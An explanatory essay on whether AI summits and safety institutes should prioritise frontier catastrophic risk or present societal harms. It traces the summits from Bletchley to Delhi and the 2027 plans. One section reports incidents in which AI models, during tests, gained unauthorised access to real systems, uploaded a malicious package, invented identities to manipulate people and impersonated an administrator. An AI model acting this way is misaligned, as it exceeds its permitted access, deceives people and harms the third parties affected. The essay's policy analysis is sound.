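# Frontier catastrophic risk or broader societal harms: what AI safety institutes and summits should focus on

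## The AI summits since 2023 and how their agendas changed

AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. Over the same years, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced AI.

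People have disagreed from the start about what the summits and institutes should work on. Some want them to concentrate on catastrophic risk, the chance of very large-scale harm such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Others want them to address the harm AI already does, such as when a biased system rejects a job applicant. Several host governments have preferred to focus on economic growth and wider access to the technology, and the official agenda has moved mostly in that direction.

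### What summits and institutes can do

A summit produces a declaration for governments to sign, but it cannot make law. Some summits also produce voluntary pledges from companies, and occasionally one leads to lasting work such as the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The lead host chooses the themes and has changed each time, which explains much of why the agendas changed.

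An AI safety institute is a standing body whose technical staff can run tests, do research and write guidance. Most institutes have no power to regulate, so they see unreleased models only if companies agree to show them. The US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works this way. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists CAISI's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

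"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines it as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that have dangerous capabilities. "Societal harms" are harms from AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, unfair dismissal, misinformation and concentrated economic power. The two categories overlap because the governments at Bletchley listed disinformation among the dangers that frontier systems might amplify, and a fake news story can mislead voters however advanced the model that produced it.

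### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK set five objectives for the first summit. Four concerned frontier AI: agreeing on its risks, starting an international process, deciding what companies should do, and finding areas for joint research. The fifth was to showcase good uses of AI. The government justified the narrow scope by calling frontier risks the most urgent and dangerous. In an open letter before the summit, in October 2023, critics objected that the plan neglected people whom AI was already harming.

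Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) emphasized that both the United States and China had agreed to the declaration.

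Although the declaration is known for its focus on frontier risk, an early passage also covers human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, all of which the signatories called critically important. But the work programme at the end deals only with frontier risk. It commits the signatories to building a shared scientific understanding of that risk and developing policies, tests and public-sector expertise to address it. For bias and privacy, the signatories pointed to efforts under way in other forums.

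Not all of the roughly 150 attendees accepted this division of labour. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some suggested that AI's wider social effects might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Many wanted existing harms tackled with the same energy as frontier risks. Participants also raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. The summary records a range of views on priorities and notes that work on one set of risks does not rule out work on the other. A declaration can cover both, but a two-day meeting or an institute with a limited budget may have to choose between them.

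The most concrete promises came on the second day. Governments backed an independent report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. A smaller group agreed with leading companies on a plan for testing new models for national security, safety and societal risks before release. The UK government (2023) listed ten countries and the EU as the governments behind this plan, but not China. Participants left the harder proposals for later summits. These included making voluntary commitments legally binding and requiring developers to prove some models safe before deploying them.

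### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted a shorter, largely virtual meeting six months later and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three resulting texts. Leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had joined the Bletchley testing plan signed the declaration and an annex stating their ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, but China signed none of the three texts.

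The ministers' statement is the strongest agreement governments have reached on frontier risk. It describes two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deception or by self-replication without human approval. The ministers planned to define thresholds at which a model's risk would count as severe unless developers reduced it, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The statement also covers small businesses, energy use, retraining, digital divides and linguistic diversity. It does not mention bias, discrimination or surveillance by name, although the ministers affirmed a duty to guard against the "full spectrum" of AI risks.

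Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai among them. Zhipu.ai signed even though the Chinese government had stayed out of the arrangement. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework, state the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and neither develop nor deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

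This is the strongest promise any of the summits has produced, but nobody can enforce it, and the companies set their own thresholds. Nearly two years later, the think tank IAPS reported in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that several signatories had still not published the frameworks and that openness to outside evaluation was uneven.

### Paris, February 2025

France dropped "safety" from the title and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Its five themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Public-interest AI means data, models and tools built for public benefit, including ones that would earn private firms little profit.

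Of the four summits, Paris gave the most official attention to societal questions. Its final statement included plans for a platform to support public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study how AI affects work. On frontier risk, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul.

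Sixty-one signatories, including France, Germany, India, China and the African Union, backed the statement, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, wanted less focus on safety, the summits' original subject, and Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety". A spokesperson for the British government, which had started the summits, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security, which had also been one of the original subjects.

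### New Delhi, February 2026

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit. It was the first summit of the series in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with a little over 1,000 in Paris. The organisers arranged the summit around seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

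*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, follows these pillars. Under most of them, the signatories "take note" of a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared library of successful applications. The text does not mention frontier AI, human rights, bias or privacy. Its section on trust covers security, industry-led measures and technical tools.

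| Summit | Who backed the main text | Frontier AI in the text | Human rights in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes, with a warning of catastrophic harm | Yes, along with bias and privacy |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 27 and the EU for the ministers' statement | Yes, with a plan for severe-risk thresholds | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 signatories, without the US and UK | Only a reference to earlier voluntary commitments | Yes |
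| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at adoption, later 91, with the US, UK and China | No | No |

The US signed this text after declining to sign the one in Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) links the signature to the text's emphasis on voluntary and non-binding cooperation, since Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the delegation, told the same summit that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Signing commits a country to so little that the long list of endorsers is weak evidence of agreement.

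Companies also made new pledges to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. IAPS called this a retreat from Seoul, which seems right, because the Seoul pledge included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below set thresholds. Meanwhile, executives on stage described AI as advancing faster than ever. Perrigo (2026) reported from Delhi, in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

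The move away from frontier risk did not please those who had asked for attention to present harms. Amnesty International complained that the India AI Impact Summit had failed to secure concrete commitments against destructive practices by governments and companies, JURIST reported in *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Amnesty pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, and argued that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules. India's Internet Freedom Foundation dismissed the event as "spectacle". Alanoca and Okolo add that civil society groups were missing from the main discussions on the day the chief executives spoke, and they see the Delhi summit as continuing a turn towards innovation and national champions that began in Paris.

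Between Seoul and Delhi, the summits devoted less time and text to frontier risk and used most of that space for economic growth and access to AI. Advocates of binding rights protections had wanted a wider agenda, but they had not asked for this focus. The usual picture of the dispute as catastrophic risk versus societal harms therefore does not fit these events well.

### The case for putting access first

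The hosts had serious reasons for their choice. Exclusion from a useful technology is itself a present harm. If AI can help a rural clinic with diagnoses or teach a child in a language with few textbooks, then people are worse off each year they go without it, and the poorest lose the most. The means of building AI are also concentrated in very few countries. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else.

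Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Perrigo that frontier development happens mostly in the United States, a little in China and almost nowhere else, so the two countries do not need the rest of the world's input. Leicht meant this as a reason to expect little from global talks. A host like India can instead conclude that a hundred governments with no power over frontier laboratories should spend their few days together on things they can change, such as skills, infrastructure and languages.

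Capacity also matters for safety. A government with no engineers or computing power cannot test a dangerous model or check whether a welfare algorithm discriminates. The UN panel made a similar point when it traced the divide between countries to both their access to AI and their capacity to influence its development, including their ability to govern it. On this view, access comes first because protection against both kinds of harm depends on it.

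France's main concern was dependence on foreign AI companies. In Delhi, President Emmanuel Macron praised India for building small models that run on smartphones, and argued that both India and Europe had chosen independence. A country that runs its hospitals and schools on a few foreign companies' systems gives those companies power over its public life, and public-interest AI is meant to offer an alternative. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI auditing company, defended the Indian framing, telling Perrigo that it made talking about happiness, welfare and flourishing credible.

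However, countries without a frontier laboratory still have reason to care about severe risks, since they too could suffer an engineered epidemic or an attack on their power grid. The hosts also used the summits to attract investment. India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges around its summit, according to IAPS, and Perrigo described both Paris and Delhi as partly trade fairs. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, was still waiting in Delhi for a discussion of lost jobs, though India's large technology workforce may be especially exposed to AI coding tools. A host can answer that access to AI requires investment. Even so, the argument supports adding capacity to the agenda much better than it supports removing severe risk from the text, and the ministers' statement in Seoul had covered both.

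### What Global South governments and China have asked for

Countries in the Global South hold different positions on AI, but some requests recur. In Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for national control over data, on the principle that data belongs to those who generate it, and India's wider programme aims to build AI capability at home. The declaration India drafted puts affordable access to computing, models and connectivity near the top. In July 2026, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda helped launch an AI commission with a UN agency, and the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. That month, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups put safety first. The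 ranking covers rich and poor governments together, so it is only indirect evidence of what the poorer ones want.

None of this means that these governments reject the frontier agenda. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all joined the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophe. Most of them, along with Mexico and Chile, also signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which includes passages on weapons and loss of oversight. These governments have added a demand for a share of the technology and a say in its rules.

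China also talks about access to AI, but as a supplier and a rival of the United States. Its main request is for a global AI cooperation organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai, as Gizmodo reported in *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. A year later, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up. Chinese leaders describe AI as a public good that can benefit developing countries, and in Delhi Vice Minister Chen Jiachang called for deeper cooperation on global governance and praised open-source models. Analysts at Just Security read this stance as a direct response to US export controls and talk of American dominance. China's record at the summits is consistent with a preference for broad forums. It endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and Delhi texts but did not join the testing plan or the Seoul documents,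 which came from smaller groups.

### Geneva and the G20 in 2027

Two meetings in 2027 will show whether the agenda keeps moving in the same direction. One is the Geneva summit, on 21 and 22 June, which Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will run. According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss government has given it the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of innovation, wellbeing and social progress, and the conditions for reliable and responsible AI. Both priorities are broad enough to cover almost any topic, including frontier risk. The decision to give sponsors no influence over the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results may be more revealing, and it answers one of the complaints about Delhi. Swiss minister Albert Rösti has also called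 for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance, as Swissinfo reported in July 2026.

The British plan is closer to Bletchley. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee, after a warning letter from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that humans must keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails:

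- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, with the technology kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The list does not include discrimination, surveillance or job loss, unless the fourth item is read to cover them. In the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister presented the four principles as the start of a conversation and suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that the government also plans to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

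The G20 usefully includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, but they would all have to agree. In September its members endorsed principles on emerging technologies aimed at faster innovation, investment and growth (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). That same month a White House official said that the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). A compact that creates no new body might avoid that objection, but someone would still have to carry out independent checks. On 4 December Enikos relayed a Politico account of the obstacles, which include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable (*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, 2026).

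AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Prime Minister Burnham's leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and he has admitted that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

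## The case for concentrating on catastrophic risks from frontier AI

Britain's plan for the G20 revives a position it first took in September 2023, when the UK government published *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short paper on what the Bletchley summit would discuss. *AI Safety Summit* defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing any harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm, but limited the summit to two categories of risk. The first, misuse, is when people use AI to do serious harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack. The second, loss of control, is when advanced AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

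Officials acknowledged misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but left them to national governments and to international work already under way at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. They wanted a small summit of about 100 people that would add to that work without repeating it. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, interpreted the summit's scope as covering only risks largely specific to frontier models. A biased hiring tool would fall outside that scope because a company can build one with much older technology.

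The boundary was less clear than this suggests. In a discussion paper for the same summit, the UK government (2023) singled out social harms alongside misuse and loss of control.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak explained this focus in a speech on 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He conceded that a complete loss of control over AI was very unlikely, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. But he argued that the consequences would be serious enough that leaders had to act anyway, especially when many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it. He also noted that only those developers were testing the models, while competing to build the best ones fastest, and he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". He said only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

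Sunak's proposed remedy was mild by comparison. He promised not to "rush to regulate" because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He proposed a public institute to test models, with a wider remit than the summit's, and an international panel to report on the science.

### The steps of the argument

The first argument for concentrating on catastrophic risks is their severity. A faulty welfare algorithm can ruin thousands of lives, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions, and a lasting loss of control over AI could affect everyone. Governments already spend heavily to prevent improbable disasters, such as nuclear accidents, and advocates of this focus want them to treat AI the same way.

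Irreversibility is a reason to act early. Regulators often learn from accidents, and a court can order a company to compensate people it wrongly turned down, but neither works if the first accident is too large to recover from. Releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is a smaller example of an irreversible step. Participants at Bletchley pointed out that nobody can withdraw such a model after its release, even if it turns out to have dangerous capabilities (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries*, 2023). Everyday harms such as wrongful imprisonment can be irreversible too, but society can still correct its rules afterwards.

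Advocates also argue that other bodies neglect these risks. In 2023 many countries had data protection authorities, equality laws and employment tribunals with some power over biased or intrusive systems. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies was checking whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, so a small team could hope to make a large difference. The argument is weaker now because several governments have institutes doing this work. It also assumes that regulators with power over other harms will use that power.

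The need for technical access favours a specialised state body. Testers need models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and some need secret knowledge about weapons. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations that depend on very sensitive information. But companies can refuse access to their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

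Finally, a narrow agenda might be easier for rivals to agree on. Neither China nor the United States wants terrorists to have biological weapons, but the two will not settle their differences over surveillance or free speech at a two-day meeting. Sunak defended inviting China by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. *Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats* (McElroy, 2023) reported from Bletchley that the US, the EU and China had joined in defining the danger as intentional misuse or loss of control.

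Later summits only weakly support this step. China did not endorse the Seoul texts, which were the firmest on severe risk, but it did endorse the much broader ones in Paris and New Delhi. Shared fear of these dangers helped governments describe the problem together, but it has not yet led them to agree on limits.

### How the result depends on the numbers

The severity step is an argument about expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Let *L* be the number of deaths in a catastrophe, *p* the probability that it happens in the next ten years if the institute does nothing, and *r* the fraction of that probability that the institute's work removes. The expected number of lives saved is *p* × *r* × *L*.

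To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that *L* is 10 million and that the same staff and money would reliably save 500 lives if spent instead on finding faulty medical and welfare systems. The table gives the expected number of lives saved by the work on catastrophic risk.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years (*p*) | Institute removes 0.1% of the risk | Institute removes 1% | Institute removes 10% |
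|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the institute does better to work on preventing it as long as it can remove more than 0.5% of that risk. If the chance is 0.01%, it would have to remove more than half of the risk, which would be hard for a body that cannot stop a release.

Informed people disagree about *p* over a range at least this wide. According to AJ Bell, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. British officials wrote in *Future risks of frontier AI*, an annex to the 2023 discussion paper, that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat, but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

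If the catastrophe is human extinction, with 8 billion deaths instead of 10 million, even the smallest entry in the table becomes 800 and beats the alternative. That result comes too easily, because the same method would rank almost any imaginable catastrophe above any observed harm. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies belief in God at almost any odds. Moody (2026) made this comparison in a joking label in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, an article for the technology site Techdirt. Advocates make a stronger case by showing that *p* is not tiny than by relying on the size of *L*.

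*r* deserves more attention than it gets. An institute reduces risk only if developers or ministers act on what it finds. It could even increase risk if a clean test result falsely reassures people or a test itself does damage. Each extra tester probably also adds less as the team grows. So the calculation makes a good case for having some people work on catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for having everyone do so.

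### What safety researchers and companies wanted from the summits

A week before Bletchley, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned that capabilities might advance much faster than the means of controlling them, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their list of dangers included social injustice as well as loss of control. Russell complained at the time that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies did. Earlier that year, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, had said the public's response was like ignoring an approaching asteroid.

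Leading companies said similar things. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted governments to treat AI risk as seriously as climate change and to respond sooner than they had to climate change. He suggested starting with a scientific panel like the one on climate. OpenAI published its approach to frontier risk for the summit and announced a team to study dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. At Bletchley, Dario Amodei of Anthropic presented his company's policy of tightening safeguards as models become more capable, and described such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute.

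In a February 2025 statement, Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked future summits to address keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced models, and economic disruption. Economic disruption is close to the mass automation that Britain had left off the Bletchley agenda, so even Anthropic, which wanted more attention to frontier risk, did not want quite the same agenda as Britain.

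Amodei has since gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

### The regulatory capture objection

Companies that ask for rules about their own products invite suspicion of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement that called for openness and broad access to AI. The signatories rejected the idea that tight, proprietary control of models was the only way to prevent large-scale harm. They included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain.

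Both made the accusation more bluntly elsewhere. Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, and predicted that a few companies would end up controlling AI if they succeeded. Regulation could plausibly hold back competitors in this way. A large company can absorb licensing costs that would ruin a small company. Open-weight developers would find it nearly impossible to obey a rule that made them answer for every misuse, since they cannot see who runs their models.

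Other critics feared the opposite, that companies would escape regulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calling "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that excludes existing models from governance. Four companies had promoted the term that July when they founded an industry group, and the British government put it in the name of its AI taskforce two months later.

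Defenders answered that many of the people giving the warning had nothing to gain. Bengio and Russell were academics, and Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. The Future of Life Institute has also criticized one of the companies it is accused of serving, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. Writing for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski likewise argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that governments should take Anthropic's call to slow down seriously without letting it entrench American laboratories.

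No summit has so far produced the rules that LeCun and Ng feared would crush competitors. None has required a licence, set a limit on model size or restricted open-weight releases. Even the Seoul commitments, the summits' most demanding product, are voluntary, and they were signed by Meta and Mistral AI, which both publish open-weight models.

Strait's worry fits the record better, because companies left Bletchley and Seoul with no new legal duties. But the focus on catastrophe is unlikely to be the main reason for this, since governments asked even less of companies at the summits that moved away from it.

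Capture can also be quieter, when evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the work and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. That gives readers a reason to be wary of dramatic findings about its technology, and a reason to want a public body that can see the evidence without the company's permission.

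### Whether the risks are still speculative

In 2023 the case for concentrating on catastrophic risks relied mainly on forecasts and laboratory demonstrations. Since then, models have broken into real computer systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

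The error explains much about those cases, but not what happened at AISI, where testers had deliberately allowed internet access while Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Moody adds that agents in this incident invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

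Moody describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks together, and imitated an administrator's username with a look-alike Cyrillic letter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that by July, OpenAI's agents were hacking other companies.

These events bear directly on one part of the loss-of-control claim, that capable systems will sometimes cross limits while pursuing a task. They also show that developers can be slow to notice. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a set containing the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. But people did regain control, and the models in the Anthropic and AISI tests ran without the safeguards used in the released versions. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word suggests a rebellious character and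 hides the human decisions that let them loose.

METR's evaluators doubted the much larger claim that misaligned models, ones whose behaviour departs from what their developers intend, could already cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was probably low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and drew only on that report. Anthropic had a right of veto but made no redactions.

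This is evidence against the claim for today's models, but it offers little reassurance about later ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. On METR's largely software-based tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, safety judgements that rely on models' limited abilities may soon be out of date.

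Some of this speed may come from AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement, has not happened. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that people still set research priorities and judge the results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

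AISI's directors gave the most prominent official warning on 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that, on the current course, AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that they "remain highly uncertain", in a passage that the prime minister read to Parliament and Byrne reproduces. According to The Straits Times, they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is the considered opinion of people with unusual access to the models, but it is a forecast, and they give no probability.

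The evidence on misuse is strongest for cyberattacks. The directors reported that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026 and was shorter still with the newest models (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Britain's cybersecurity centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack that month forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, which is serious harm but still far from mass casualties. The government suspects that AI tools enabled the attack.

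We can learn little from any of this about biological weapons, which were central to the Bletchley case. Outsiders may never see the best evidence, because governments have good reason to keep test results on this risk secret.

Extinction would require much more than happened in the 2026 incidents. A system would have to pursue aims opposed to human ones for a long time, hide them, and resist attempts to shut it down. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in copying themselves across the internet in real conditions, though some of the necessary skills were improving. Yudkowsky and his co-authors, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, still see the summer's events as a step in that direction. The House of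 Lords Library reports that experts disagree about whether and when active loss of control will become a significant risk.

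## The case for covering the harms AI already does

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a "missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* lists Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

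Critics of the summit complained that it dwelt on remote risks when employers could already fire people by algorithm and lenders could unfairly profile applicants by identity or postcode. They also named biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and the pressure on artists and small businesses as a few large companies gained power. They argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

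They also complained that the workers and communities most affected by AI had little part in a closed event, while the companies that built frontier systems helped to shape the rules. A government could address this complaint without broadening the agenda, for example by inviting trade unions to a summit on biological weapons. It could also add jobs and fairness to the agenda but discuss them only with chief executives. New Delhi's broad agenda in 2026 did not satisfy the complaint about participation.

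Twelve of the few critics admitted to Bletchley signed a joint statement there, which appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They wanted governments to start by enforcing the laws that already applied to AI, then pass new ones to require independent testing, give people redress, and let regulators impose penalties. They rejected voluntary measures and, like Sunak a few days earlier, objected to companies checking their own work. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a think tank that works on extreme risks. Legally required independent testing would help against those risks too, so signing the statement was consistent with its work.

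### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The AI Fringe, a series of public events in London and elsewhere in Britain during the week of the summit, was meant to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI. Its partners came from companies, universities and civil society. Even the companies that contributed to its closing paper wanted the government to put present-day effects first, while also preparing for existential risks.

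At a related workshop, participants had 45 minutes to design an alternative summit. The organisers gave them a parliamentary committee's list of twelve challenges, including bias, privacy and existential risk, and added some of their own. Freeguard recounts in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* that the participants chose people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth, none of which were on the committee's list. The participants had chosen to attend, so their votes are weak evidence of what the wider public would choose.

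The People's Panel on AI was an attempt to hear from people who had not volunteered themselves as campaigners or experts. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a plan for twelve members of the public, whom the Sortition Foundation would select at random. Eleven took part. They spent four days in London questioning experts, trying out AI tools, attending Fringe sessions and discussing what they had heard with professional facilitators. On the last day they presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023) records in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*:

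- a global governing body for AI that includes the Global South
- a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
- public education about AI's risks and opportunities
- training for people whose work changes, perhaps with a fund that employers pay into
- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being
- inclusive collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs
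- transparency, for example through a "black box" record that investigators could open after an accident
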